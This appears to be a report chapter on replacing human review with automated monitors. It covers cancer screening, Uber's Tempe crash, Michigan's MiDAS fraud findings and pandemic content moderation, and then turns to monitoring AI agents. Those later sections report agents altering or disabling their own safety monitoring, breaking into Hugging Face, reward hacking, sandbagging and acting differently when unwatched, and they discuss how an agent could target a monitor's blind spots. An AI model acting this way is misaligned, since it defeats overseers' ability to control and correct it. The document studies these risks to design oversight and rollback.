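By the time results on the slow measure are available, hospitals may no longer use the software that was tested. Denmark's rollout and MASAI both began with version 1.7 of Transpara. Version 2.1 became available in December 2024, more than a year before the MASAI result, and Denmark's Capital Region has since switched to it.

Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, ran both versions on 117,709 old Norwegian screenings. The new version gave the top score of 10 to 93.5% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, up from 87.1%. The share of interval cancers given the top score barely changed, from 45.0% to 44.5%, although 23 of the 200 rose to that score and 24 fell below it.

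An update can therefore change a rollout unintentionally. Suppose Norway had used Denmark's later rule, with one radiologist for scores of 7 or lower. Under the old version, 32 of the cancers that radiologists had found and 61 interval cancers would have gone to a single reader. Under the new version, 10 and 67 would have. The update reduces the total, but only by sending fewer of the cancers that two radiologists had already found to a single reader.

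Regulators have tried to avoid requiring a new approval for every update. In the United States, section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act allows a maker to submit a "predetermined change control plan" for a medical device. If the regulator approves the plan, the maker can carry out the changes described in it without a new application. Article 43 of the European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that keep learning after release. A substantial modification requires a new assessment, but changes that the maker specified in the original assessment do not count as substantial modifications.

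These rules can establish that an updated product is still acceptable in general, but not whether a score of 7 is still a safe cutoff for removing the second reader at a particular hospital. That depends on the hospital's own equipment, patients and radiologists. A hospital should treat a major update as a new step in the rollout, with its own pass mark.

MASAI's researchers have stored the trial's mammograms so that they can run them through new versions of the software and compare the results with known outcomes, including interval cancers. This test can't show how radiologists would react to the new scores, so Lång and colleagues also call for continuous monitoring of the software in use.

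## When human reviewers are withdrawn too early, and how to restore them

The breast screening programmes in Denmark and Sweden kept at least one radiologist on every mammogram, so a person could still catch a cancer the AI had rated unlikely. Other organisations have withdrawn people with far fewer safeguards in place. Uber removed one of the two operators from its automated test cars in 2017. Michigan let a computer system make findings of benefit fraud from 2013 to 2015, and YouTube and Facebook sent content reviewers home in March 2020. Uber then needed nine months to resume testing with two operators, and Michigan needed two years to re-examine its old findings. Restoring human review can take so long that an organisation should plan for it before its reviewers leave.

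### Uber's test cars in Tempe

Until autumn 2017, two people rode in each of Uber's test cars. One sat behind the wheel, watched the road and stood ready to take over. The other followed the car's path on a laptop and noted anything unusual. In September and October, after fitting a tablet that made the note-taking simpler, Uber gave both jobs to the person behind the wheel. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board's accident report, *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), this let Uber put more test cars on the road.

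On the evening of 18 March 2018, one of the cars struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The last seconds went as follows:

- 5.6 seconds before impact, the driving system detected her. It classified her variously as a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object, and ignored her earlier positions each time the label changed, so it never predicted her path correctly. Its design also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk.
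- 1.2 seconds before impact, it recognised an emergency. It then held back from braking for one second, which Uber intended as protection against false alarms and as time for the operator to take over.
- 0.2 seconds before impact, it sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. Uber had designed it not to brake hard if braking could no longer prevent the crash.
- 0.02 seconds before impact, the operator took the wheel.

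The operator had looked down for about five of the last six seconds, and her phone had been streaming a television show for the whole trip. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to see the woman and react in time to prevent the crash.

The car also had Volvo's emergency braking, which could detect pedestrians. Uber's system switched it off whenever the car drove itself, partly because the two systems' radars might interfere with each other. When Volvo simulated the crash with its braking switched on, the car avoided the woman in 17 of 20 variations of her movements and slowed to under 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly, but in a British test with a dummy on a closed course, the car also avoided the collision or slowed significantly.

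With the factory braking off and the second operator gone, Uber depended on one person to notice hazards in time, and it rarely checked whether that person was watching. Each car had a camera facing the operator, but supervisors usually reviewed the video only after someone reported a problem. Even so, between April 2017 and February 2018 they found 18 operators breaking the company's phone rules. Finding that many with so few checks strongly suggested that others were doing the same. The NTSB found no sign that anyone had reviewed the Tempe operator's video before the crash, and Uber had rewarded her for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

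A second operator might not have prevented the death, since the person with the laptop also had reasons to look away from the road. But streaming a show for 39 minutes is much harder with a colleague in the next seat, and the NTSB counts a colleague's presence, as a reminder of one's duties, among the protections Uber gave up. The operator broke a clear rule, and the NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause, with Uber's weak oversight contributing. But Uber employed 254 operators in Tempe alone, so it had to expect that some would break the rule.

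Uber stopped all its road tests the next day. When it resumed on 20 December 2018, each car carried two people again, the factory braking stayed on, and a new camera sounded a chime and alerted a supervisor if the driver looked away for several seconds. Almost a year later, Uber was still testing only on a one-mile loop, at up to 25 miles an hour instead of 45. It changed so much at once that its later record can't show how much the second operator contributed.

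### Michigan's automated fraud findings

In Michigan, a finding of unemployment fraud requires proof that the claimant was overpaid because of an intentional falsehood or omission. Judging intent is hard, and a consulting firm on the project thought that the agency's staff were too reluctant to find fraud. It recommended automation partly to change that. The resulting system, the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), went live on 1 October 2013. The US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* describes how it could handle a case from start to finish:

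1. MiDAS compared benefit claims with employers' wage records. If an employer gave only a total for the quarter, MiDAS spread it evenly over the 13 weeks.
2. If somebody seemed to have earned wages while claiming benefits, MiDAS sent a questionnaire.
3. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, MiDAS recorded intentional fraud. It did the same for certain answers, such as "I needed the money", even if the claimant denied any intent to mislead.
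4. It demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the overpayment. If the claimant didn't pay, the state could take tax refunds and wages.

Spreading wages evenly across a quarter could make an honest person look dishonest. If somebody earned $6,500 in the first five weeks, lost the job and claimed benefits for the remaining eight, MiDAS would assign $500 to every week, and the claimant would seem to have worked through all eight weeks of benefits.

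Failure to reply was also poor evidence of fraud. Online claimants got a generic email that didn't mention fraud, and the agency kept sending letters to postal addresses after earlier ones had been returned. The agency told one woman who didn't answer, and who says she never saw the questionnaire, to repay $7,095 and pay a $28,380 penalty. It later reversed the finding.

The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency eventually reviewed every fraud finding from this period that had not already gone to appeal. It published the results in *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017).

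| How the original finding was made | Findings reviewed | Reversed |
|---|---|---|
| By the computer program | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by the program, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |

Overall, the agency reversed about 70% of the findings. This is the clearest available comparison of decisions with and without staff, but neither percentage is a pure error rate. In most of the reversed cases, people had received money they weren't entitled to but had not intended fraud. The reviewers also overturned every finding that rested only on an unanswered questionnaire, including any where the claimant had committed fraud. Cases referred to an investigator may also have differed from the rest before they were referred.

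Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) reported the better-known figure of 93%, which came from an earlier review of only some of the cases. The share of findings that were automated is also disputed. The table implies 64%, but the court cites an agency estimate that only about 14.8% were potentially the result of "auto-adjudication". The share depends on what counts as automated, because staff could carry out some steps and MiDAS others.

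The 44% matters as much as the 85% because it means that an investigator's involvement often failed to prevent a bad finding. One reason is that staff could decide cases using the same decision trees as MiDAS, and a person who applies the same faulty rule to the same data adds very little protection. Another reason is the wage formula. In a partial count of cases with staff involvement, the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) reported 6,872 reversals among 14,454 cases, and 72% of the reversals involved averaged wages. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20%.

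The harm here came mostly from false accusations, which are easier to measure than missed fraud because the agency had a record of every accusation. It could have rechecked a random sample of them from the first month. The review doesn't measure how much fraud MiDAS missed, because it covered only people whom the agency had found guilty. The published figures also don't include a reversal rate from before MiDAS, so nobody can say exactly how much worse the findings became.

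The head of the agency's policy unit testified that he had advised against the decision trees for fraud and that nobody followed his advice, according to the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment*. The director had automatic findings switched off in August 2015, after staff told her that the system was finding fraud too often. By then claimants had sued. A month later she was still defending the practice to the US Department of Labor, which concluded in November that the practice violated federal law.

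Turning the feature off stopped new automatic findings but didn't correct old ones. The state continued to collect money from one claimant's wages and tax refunds until July 2016. The agency completed its review only in August 2017, when it was refunding more than $20.8 million. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's announcement *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer-determined fraud cases* (2017) says that a legal settlement made the changes since August 2015 binding. Michigan also banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies a computer identified, as the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants’ Motions* notes.

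Compensation took longer still. In January 2024, more than eight years after the switch-off, a court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in a state case (Carr, 2024, *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency’s Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*). In a separate federal case, an appeals court ruled for two of the agency's supervisors in 2023 because the remaining claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law (Sutton, 2023, *Cahoo v. SAS Institute*).

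### YouTube and Facebook in spring 2020

The pandemic forced YouTube and Facebook to withdraw their reviewers, so they couldn't choose when to do it. Before then, YouTube's software flagged videos and people decided whether they broke the rules, clearing millions of flagged videos every quarter. YouTube's *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19* (2020) describes the company's two options once most of this human review stopped. It could remove only what its remaining reviewers had time to assess, which would leave more harmful videos up, or it could let the software remove far more by itself, including many harmless videos, and it chose the second.

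YouTube removed 11.4 million videos from April to June 2020. This was roughly double the previous quarter's total, which TheWrap's *YouTube Removes Twice as Much Content After Shift Away From Human Moderators* gives as 5.6 million and Tubefilter (2020) gives as 6.1 million. Removals more than tripled for violent extremism and child safety, where YouTube deliberately accepted more mistakes.

The share of appeals that succeeded rose from 25% to 50%. Uploaders appealed fewer than 3% of removals, so YouTube reversed less than 1.5% of removals on appeal. The share of removals that were wrong is higher than the share reversed, since many people whose videos were wrongly removed will not have appealed. But the 50% success rate can't be applied to all removals, because people with a good case are more likely to appeal. The trend is more informative, because removals only doubled from the previous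 quarter while the number of videos restored on appeal roughly quadrupled. Both the number of appeals and their success rate had doubled.

YouTube also reduced the harm from its mistakes. It mostly stopped issuing strikes, its formal penalties against a channel, for videos that no person had reviewed, and it assigned extra staff to appeals. Michigan, by contrast, imposed heavy penalties based on findings that no person had checked.

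Facebook's experience shows the opposite error, leaving harmful material up. *Community Standards Enforcement Report, August 2020* (Rosen, 2020) says that with fewer reviewers, the company acted on less suicide and self-injury content on Facebook and Instagram, and on less child nudity and sexual exploitation on Instagram. The drop could also mean that people posted less of this material, but Facebook blamed the shortage of reviewers. It relied on people both to judge the material and to help its software find further copies, so losing them weakened the software too. The company says it still prioritized the most harmful content.

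Over the same months, Facebook's removals and other actions against hate speech rose from 9.6 million to 22.5 million. Some of that increase came from better software and expanding automation to more languages. The share of this content that Facebook found before any user reported it also rose, from 89% to 95%. That share doesn't measure how much of all hate speech Facebook caught, because it leaves out what neither the software nor users found.

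Outsiders could see only some of the moderation errors. Uploaders knew when YouTube had removed their videos, and YouTube had warned them in March to expect more removals. Nobody has a similar record of the harmful posts that stayed up. With fewer reviewers, Facebook couldn't always offer appeals, which hid wrongful removals, and it couldn't estimate how common violent content and adult nudity were on its platform, which hid harmful posts it had missed.

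It is unclear how much human review returned. In August 2020, Facebook said that "many" reviewers were working again from home and a smaller number in offices. YouTube said it was assigning reviewers to the most important areas as they became able to return. Neither statement included numbers. Since neither company fully restored its old arrangement in that quarter, we can't tell from their figures how quickly errors fell once people came back.

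YouTube's choice seems reasonable for an emergency, because a platform can restore a video but can't undo the harm to someone who has already seen dangerous material. The argument is weaker when the removed video contains urgent information, or when nobody has time to review appeals.

### How far the failures apply to current AI

These cases are well documented because something went wrong or because an emergency forced companies to explain themselves. Organisations that withdrew their reviewers without trouble rarely attract a federal investigation or a class action, so these cases can't show how often early withdrawal causes harm.

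The technology was also much weaker than current AI. Uber's system could not anticipate a pedestrian crossing between junctions, a flaw the company fixed before it resumed testing. MiDAS followed fixed rules and could not judge intent. A current language model could at least read a claimant's explanation and detect that the letters had been returned, so its decisions would probably be reversed far less than 85% of the time.

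The management failures are more likely to carry over. Uber had cameras but seldom reviewed the video, and Michigan kept treating people who didn't reply as guilty while its letters were coming back undelivered. Better AI does not fix either problem and may make both easier to ignore, since the NTSB cites research showing that people are worse at noticing failures in systems that rarely fail.

The dates also show that stopping an automated process is different from restoring human review.

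| | People withdrew | Automated process stopped | Human review restored |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uber | September–October 2017 | 19 March 2018 | 20 December 2018 |
| Michigan | 1 October 2013 | August 2015 | August 2015 for new findings, August 2017 for old ones |
| YouTube and Facebook | March 2020 | Never | Partly, by August 2020 |

The harder it is for an organisation to pause the activity under review, the faster it needs to be able to bring its reviewers back. Uber could stop its test cars because nobody depended on them, and Michigan could leave a fraud case undecided for a few months with little harm. YouTube and Facebook could not pause in the same way because people kept uploading.

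### What a workable rollback needs

Coding tools that go back to asking the user after repeated blocks can restore human review instantly because the user is usually already there. An organisation that has reassigned or dismissed its reviewers needs to settle five things in advance.

A **trigger** is a measured result that starts the rollback. Suppose people recheck 100 random fraud findings every month and normally reverse 10 of them. If the trigger is 20 reversals, chance alone would set it off in about one month in 500. With a true reversal rate of 44% or 85%, it would almost certainly go off in the first month. Michigan's automatic findings ran for 22 months. The recheck works only if the people doing it gather their own evidence, for example by phoning the claimant, because anyone who reused the wage formula would repeat its mistakes.

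Harm that the AI monitor misses is harder to use as a trigger for restoring human reviewers because it takes longer to find. An organisation can plant test cases to detect misses sooner, and it can decide that a single miss of a specified severity is enough to bring reviewers back.

Somebody needs the authority to order a rollback to human review without asking those who benefit from keeping the AI monitor on. In Michigan, the policy head could object, but only the director could turn off the feature. At Uber, the head of operations also served as safety manager, although operations gained from having more cars on the road. After the crash, Uber created a separate safety department and let any employee request a halt to testing.

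Replacement reviewers need to be trained staff with access to the case system, current knowledge of the rules and recent practice, because reviewers may have lost skill or attention while the AI monitor did the work. They also need permission to disagree with the monitor's earlier decisions. In Michigan, having staff present did not by itself provide independent judgement.

The organisation should state how many days it needs before human reviewers can handle the whole caseload, and what it will do until then. It could pause the activity, let cases wait, or keep the AI monitor running with tighter limits. It also needs a plan for decisions the monitor has already made, including a halt to penalties and collections that depend on them.

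In regular drills, people take back a random share of live cases for a day or a week while the AI monitor runs in shadow mode. The drills test whether logins and staffing plans work, and measure how fast people now work. With planted cases, they also measure people's catch rate. None of the organisations above reported such drills, so the case for them rests on reasoning rather than evidence that they work. If people now catch less than the monitor does, more harm will get through during a drill, so the monitor's most serious alarms should still reach somebody who can act.

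Returning to human review can be the wrong response even when an AI monitor has clearly become worse. If a bad update cut the catch rate of Claude Code's classifier from 89% to 50%, switching it off and relying on reviewers like Anthropic's testers, who caught 13.6%, would miss far more than leaving it on. Anthropic would do better to return to the previous version, restrict what agents can do, or have careful people review alongside the classifier. The decision to return to human review should therefore depend on how the AI monitor compares with the people who would replace it, as well as with its own past results.

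### How many people it takes to take back a caseload

Suppose an AI monitor reviews 10,000 cases a day, seven days a week. A person needs three minutes per case and can spend five hours of a shift on careful review, which makes 100 cases a day. The staffing follows in three steps:

1. To review 10,000 cases, 100 people have to be on duty each day.
2. If each works five days out of seven, the organisation needs 140.
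3. If one in eight of those is away at any time on leave, sick or in training, it needs 160.

Dividing the caseload by each person's daily output gives 100 reviewers, but the organisation needs 160. The estimate of three minutes per case matters just as much. If reviewers are out of practice and take six minutes, the organisation needs 320 people.

Now suppose it kept only 32 of the 160. On an average day 20 of them are on duty and can review 2,000 cases, so 8,000 go unreviewed. If hiring and training bring capacity up steadily over the following weeks, the backlog peaks at

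(cases per day − starting capacity per day) × days to full capacity / 2.

If the team takes eight weeks to reach full capacity, the backlog grows to 8,000 × 56 / 2, or 224,000 cases, which is more than three weeks' work for the entire restored team. Reaching full capacity only stops the backlog from growing. If the organisation then employs 16 extra people, they can clear 1,000 old cases a day and will finish more than nine months after the rollback began.

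| Reviewers kept | Time to full capacity | Peak backlog | Time to clear it with 16 extra people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 | 8 weeks | 224,000 | 32 weeks |
| 32 | 2 weeks | 56,000 | 8 weeks |
| None | 2 weeks | 70,000 | 10 weeks |

In this example, reaching full capacity quickly matters more than keeping a small permanent team. An organisation that has no active reviewers but can recall trained people from other jobs within two weeks ends up with less than a third of the backlog of one that kept 32 reviewers and has to recruit the rest. Those people have to be available in practice, which is a good reason to run drills. The organisation also still needs some active reviewers to recheck the AI monitor's work, because otherwise nothing will trigger the recall.

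A backlog is also possible only if cases can wait. If each one needs an answer within a day, the organisation has to let the 8,000 unreviewed cases go ahead, stop them, or send them back to the AI monitor. Reviewing the riskiest cases first helps, but a monitor that has just failed may also rank risk badly. For a few weeks, simple rules are safer, such as sending every permanent deletion to a person. The organisation could also cut the activity to a fifth, which would reduce the caseload to the 2,000 that its remaining reviewers can handle.

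Michigan's records suggest that people can take back such work if there are enough staff. The agency issued about 67,700 fraud findings over 22 months, or roughly 3,100 a month. In the first four months of 2017, its staff reviewed 14,454 old findings, or about 3,600 a month, which kept pace with the rate at which the agency had issued them. The comparison is rough because the agency didn't publish how many people the reviews took, and about a third of the cases were wage-averaging reversals, which were probably quicker than a full investigation.

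### The European Union's human oversight duty

Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively during use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, watch for malfunctions, stay aware that they may rely too much on its output, override or disregard that output, and stop the system safely. Article 26 requires organisations using such a system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

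These duties now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act, such as decisions on public benefits, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI built into products that other EU safety laws already regulate. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 respectively, but the European Parliament and the Council agreed in 2026 to postpone them.

These duties cover some of what a workable rollback needs, especially authority and training. They don't specify how many reviewers are needed, how quickly they must reach full capacity or how often to hold drills. In the example above, an organisation could give one well-trained person a stop button and still not have enough reviewers for 10,000 cases the next morning.

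The Act might not have covered any of the three failures directly. It leaves most requirements for cars to separate vehicle law, and ordinary content moderation isn't on its list of high-risk uses. Benefit decisions are on the list, but the Act's introductory text excludes software that only carries out rules written by people. This exclusion could well apply to MiDAS, whose rules caused the harm.

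## Handing over the monitoring of AI agents

An AI agent may act differently if it can find out that people have stopped reviewing its work, whereas a mammogram looks the same whether one radiologist reads it or two. An AI monitor's record from before the handover may then be a poor guide to what it will catch afterwards, even if nobody has changed the monitor. This is a central problem for AI control, the field that designs safety measures meant to hold even if an AI system works against its overseers.

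### How agents differ from other things people review

Agents can do damage much faster than people can check their work. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) examines Google DeepMind's argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by secretly pursuing its own goals. DeepMind argued in part that ordinary oversight already stops all but the most skilled employees from sabotaging a company. The reviewers reply that AI systems act faster and on a larger scale than employees, and may produce more than people can realistically review.

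Their example of speed is a 2012 failure that involved no AI. The trading firm Knight Capital installed faulty software that sent more than four million orders into the stock market in 45 minutes, about 1,500 a second. The firm lost more than $460 million. One bad change that got past the ordinary checks was enough to cause this, without any deception.

Barrett and colleagues add that AI systems' failures are more closely correlated than employees'. If a company runs 1,000 copies of a model that misreads a rule, all the copies may misread it on the same day.

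Agents may also respond to being watched. Chan and colleagues note that the most advanced models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them and adjust their behaviour. People do this too, as when drivers slow down near speed cameras or uploaders learn what a platform's software removes. Monitoring agents therefore differs more from checking mammograms, which can't react to being checked, than from checking benefit claims or online videos, which come from people who can.

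Unlike a tumour that software screens for, an AI agent may be able to change its monitor. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that coding agents inside OpenAI can read the documentation and code behind some safeguards, and sometimes try to alter them.

Finally, the agent and the monitor may have had the same training. If that training led both to treat a destructive command as harmless, the agent will run the command and the monitor will approve it. The monitor then adds less protection than its catch rate suggests, as does a second radiologist who overlooks the same cancers as the first.

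Chan and colleagues point out that AI systems leave extensive logs, including the chain of thought, the text in which a model reasons before it acts. A radiologist, for example, leaves no such record of what she noticed and dismissed. These logs make agents' work easier to audit than similar human work, provided that somebody can read them and that they are accurate.

### How OpenAI monitors its own coding agents

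In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitors the coding agents that its own employees use. According to IT Brief UK, the process has four steps:

1. The agent finishes a session.
2. Within 30 minutes, a monitor built on the company's GPT-5.4 Thinking model reads the full record: the messages, the agent's chain of thought, its commands and their results.
3. If the agent seems to have gone against the user's intent or the company's security rules, the monitor assigns the case a category and a severity level.
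4. The system alerts staff, who investigate.

The monitor had run for five months and covered tens of millions of sessions, far more than people could have read. For most of this work, it added a check where there had been none, so a performance gap is unlikely. The main danger is a belief gap, in which managers overestimate the monitor.

The 30 minutes begin when the session ends, so if an agent deletes a database in the first minute of a three-hour session, the alert could arrive almost three and a half hours later. Approval classifiers like the one in Claude Code judge each action before it can do damage, but without knowing what comes next. OpenAI says a shorter delay would make its system more useful for security and might eventually allow it to check actions before they happen.

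About 1,000 conversations set off alerts of moderate severity, many of them because staff were deliberately testing the system. No real conversation reached the highest level, which OpenAI reserves for rare and serious cases such as coherent scheming. The monitor flagged every interaction that employees had separately reported, as well as some that they had not reported.

That last result is weaker evidence than it sounds, because employees report what they notice and their reports probably overrepresent the obvious cases, much as the cancers that radiologists have already found overrepresent the visible ones. OpenAI says it cannot yet confidently measure how much the monitor misses in open-ended real work without more targeted tests.

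A rough calculation shows why this is hard. Suppose the monitor covered 30 million sessions, and people carefully read 3,000 sessions it had not flagged and found nothing wrong. By the rule used earlier for shadow runs, up to one session in 1,000 could still contain misbehaviour, which would be 30,000 sessions, or 30 times the number of moderate alerts. Planting cases of known kinds of misbehaviour would give a catch rate for those kinds much sooner.

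Less than 0.1% of traffic was outside the system, but out of 30 million sessions that could still be as many as 30,000. Most of these come from custom or local setups, which may also lack other safeguards.

### A test of AI auditors

Researchers can measure an AI monitor's catch rate only with records in which people have already identified the misbehaviour. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published 10,919 agent transcripts for this purpose, 2,690 of them reviewed by hand. It focused on reward hacking (getting a good score by breaking the rules of a task) and sandbagging (deliberately doing worse than one can). The best monitors caught 80% to 90% of these cases at a false-alarm rate of 5%.

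In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) repeated the test with two of the original models and three newer ones. At the same false-alarm rate, the strongest auditors caught nearly all the reward hacking and around 80% of the sandbagging. Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are extremely useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but that the models they tested cannot feasibly be used to catch nearly every case.

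False alarms are the main obstacle. OpenTools' *AI Auditors Catch Agent Misbehavior But Flood Reviewers With False Alarms* reports a study with 3,000 false alarms for every 2,000 real catches. Most workplaces would probably see a worse ratio, because misbehaviour should be rarer there than in the study. The table applies an 80% catch rate and a 5% false-alarm rate to a million sessions.

| Sessions with misbehaviour | Caught | Missed | False alarms | False alarms per catch |
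|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 32,000 | 8,000 | 48,000 | 1.5 |
| 1% | 8,000 | 2,000 | 49,500 | 6 |
| 0.1% | 800 | 200 | 49,950 | 62 |
| 0.01% | 80 | 20 | 49,995 | 625 |

The first row has the same ratio that OpenTools reports. In the third row, people need more than 8,000 hours to clear all the false alarms at ten minutes each.

OpenAI's monitor evidently uses a far stricter threshold. If it had raised false alarms on 5% of 30 million sessions, staff would have received 1.5 million over five months, or about 10,000 a day, the caseload that required 160 people in the earlier staffing example. OpenAI reported about 1,000 moderate alerts, though there may also have been less severe ones. A stricter threshold catches less, so the 80% catch rate in these tests is a poor guide to that of a monitor that flags so few sessions.

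Estimating how common misbehaviour is can also go wrong when it is rare. An organisation can work backwards from the share of sessions that the auditor flags:

share with misbehaviour = (share flagged − false-alarm rate) / (catch rate − false-alarm rate).

Suppose an auditor flags 80% of sessions that contain misbehaviour and 5% of those that don't. If it flags 8% of all sessions, the estimated share with misbehaviour is (8 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 4%. This works well as long as the organisation knows both rates. But if only 0.1% of sessions contain misbehaviour and the true false-alarm rate is 5.1%, the estimate is 0.23%, more than double the truth. Hall and Thompson's conclusion therefore holds best for common problems, unless people recheck a sample of the flags.

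The labelled cases have weaknesses too. When METR looked for natural sandbagging, it found only some runs in which agents gave up early, none of them severe. Most of its sandbagging examples come from a model it told to underperform, and it warns that such examples are often obvious. METR found the 103 natural cases of reward hacking through suspicious scores, keyword searches and some automated screening, so the collection lacks cases that nobody would think to search for. METR says that doing well on this collection is neither sufficient nor necessary for detecting real risks.

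Access to the chain of thought helped a lot in detecting sandbagging but little in detecting reward hacking. METR suspects this is because a rule-breaking solution shows up in the code, while deliberate underperformance often leaves no trace in the finished work. A handover that relies on reading agents' reasoning therefore depends on future models continuing to reason in text that people and monitors can understand. IT Brief UK lists whether they will do so as an open question.

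### When AI analysts did the reading

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Two METR staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI investigating. They had about 1,300 transcripts, which were often many millions of tokens long (a token is a word or part of one). Even at one million tokens each, a person reading 250 words a minute would need around 40 years of full-time work to finish them.

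So the investigators gave most of the reading to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model. These produced well over 1,000 pages of analysis. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) is unusually frank about the results:

- The analysis agents made mistakes that the investigators did not notice for some time. One left out a large amount of data when preparing a chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that did not exist.
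- They often adopted the point of view of the agent whose transcript they were reading, so their summaries may have been too charitable.
- They might have been deceptive. The investigators noticed no lies but were not confident that they would have.

The second problem particularly matters for monitoring. In one case, an analysis agent's account did not make clear that another agent's action was plainly malicious. The investigators had a second analysis agent review the episode, but it made the assessment worse by suggesting that the first might have overstated the problem because other agents had approved the action.

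The analysts also ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, the same model as about 5% of the agents in the attack they were investigating. Hall and Thompson call it an open question whether a company's model can faithfully audit another model from the same company. A different company's model might share fewer blind spots with the agents, though it may have learned from much of the same text. Using one could also mean sending confidential records to a competitor.

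METR thinks that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but it also says that people could not possibly have done a similar investigation in the time available. Anyone who oversees agents at scale is in the same position, and often has to choose between an unreliable AI reader and no reader at all.

These warnings come from open-ended analysis of one very complicated incident, and METR found that better instructions helped somewhat. Just flagging suspicious sessions is an easier task. The warnings apply most directly to the next stage, when a person reads an AI-written summary of a flagged session and decides what to do. If the summary is too charitable, the person may dismiss a correct alarm.

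### What evidence from passive cases leaves out

The implications for AI control in the rest of this section are inferences from this evidence and the earlier cases, not from experiments on handing over the monitoring of agents.

Much of what hospitals have learned still applies to AI agents. Detecting rare harm requires large samples, and people who expect a monitor to be right may check less. But the assumption that the same kinds of cases will keep arriving after the human reviewers leave may not hold.

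Suppose an agent attempts 20 harmful actions a month while people review its work, and a monitor in shadow mode catches 18 of them. After the people leave, the agent attempts 60 a month, including subtler ones, and the monitor catches 42. Managers expected the monitor to miss two harmful actions a month, based on the shadow run, but it misses 18. A longer shadow run would not have revealed this, because people would still have been reviewing the agent's work.

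Current agents may not behave like this. By March 2026, OpenAI had found agents that worked around restrictions to finish a task, but no evidence of motives beyond the task itself, such as self-preservation. If agents act the same way whether or not people are watching, the evidence from screening transfers fairly well. However, OpenAI's finding comes from sessions it was monitoring, so it doesn't establish what agents would do otherwise.

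An organisation could test this by withdrawing human review from a random share of sessions, telling the agent which sessions those are, and comparing the harm later found in both groups. The test would let some extra harm through, so it should cover only work that people can undo. An agent that recognised the test might behave well throughout, so finding no difference would be weak evidence that the handover is safe. Clearly more harm in the unreviewed sessions would be a strong reason to stop the handover.

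### Average catch rates and the worst case

The average catch rate is a sensible summary for mammograms because where a cancer appears doesn't depend on where screening is weakest. The average is less informative for AI agents, since an agent working against its overseers could choose the kind of action that the monitor is least likely to catch.

Suppose a monitor misses 60% of one kind of harmful action and 2% of all others. If that kind makes up 5% of harmful actions, the monitor's average miss rate is 4.9%. This average applies to an agent that makes honest mistakes of every kind in those proportions, but the miss rate rises to 60% if an agent deliberately chooses the kind that the monitor often misses. Training could also push an agent towards that kind without any such intention, if it rewards finished tasks and blocked actions leave tasks unfinished.

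An average catch rate is even less reassuring when an agent makes repeated attempts. If a monitor catches 99% of attempts and an agent makes 100 independent ones, the chance that at least one gets through is 63%. But if the organisation suspends the agent the first time the monitor catches it, harm gets through only if the monitor misses the first attempt, which has a 1% chance of happening. How the organisation responds to a catch can matter more than raising the catch rate by another percentage point.

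Automatic suspension also interrupts harmless work, though. If each harmless action has a 5% chance of raising a false alarm, an agent has less than a 1% chance of completing 100 of them without a suspension. The rule is practical only for a few severe kinds of alarm with a very low false-alarm rate.

A more basic difficulty with planning around the worst case is that nobody can measure it. Testers can find weaknesses, but they can't show that they have found the worst one. IT Brief UK reports that OpenAI's latest monitor scored perfectly in a test where an agent tried to sabotage code changes, and that the company regards this test as easier than real work in several ways. Worst-case assumptions can also be badly wrong, as they were about Soviet missiles. The worst case should govern what an agent may do when a single miss could be catastrophic, but the average case is still the better guide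 where one miss would be tolerable and most harm comes from overeager agents.

### Authority over the monitor's settings

In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed two incidents in which its agents had weakened the company's safety monitoring while carrying out tasks, as ABC News' *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (2026) reported. Organisations that hand over monitoring should therefore prevent agents from controlling the monitor that checks them, including its threshold, alert recipients, stored records and off switch.

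Separating the agents from the controls is not enough. Barrett and colleagues distinguish between the person who gives an AI system its task, the person who reviews its work, and the person who can stop it. A developer whose agent keeps getting blocked has an obvious motive to loosen the monitor, just as Uber's operations gained from having more cars on the road. Somebody outside the developer's team should have to approve any loosening of the monitor.

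This will slow down some useful work. Coding agents now maintain a lot of internal software, probably including the monitoring software at some companies. If a faulty monitor blocks everything at two in the morning, waiting for another team prolongs the outage. An emergency override can deal with this if it expires after a few hours and alerts the team responsible for the monitor.

People may also approve changes to the monitor without reading them. This may be less likely than with ordinary commands, because such changes are rare, and Claude Code users seem to read rare requests, such as plans, more carefully than routine prompts.

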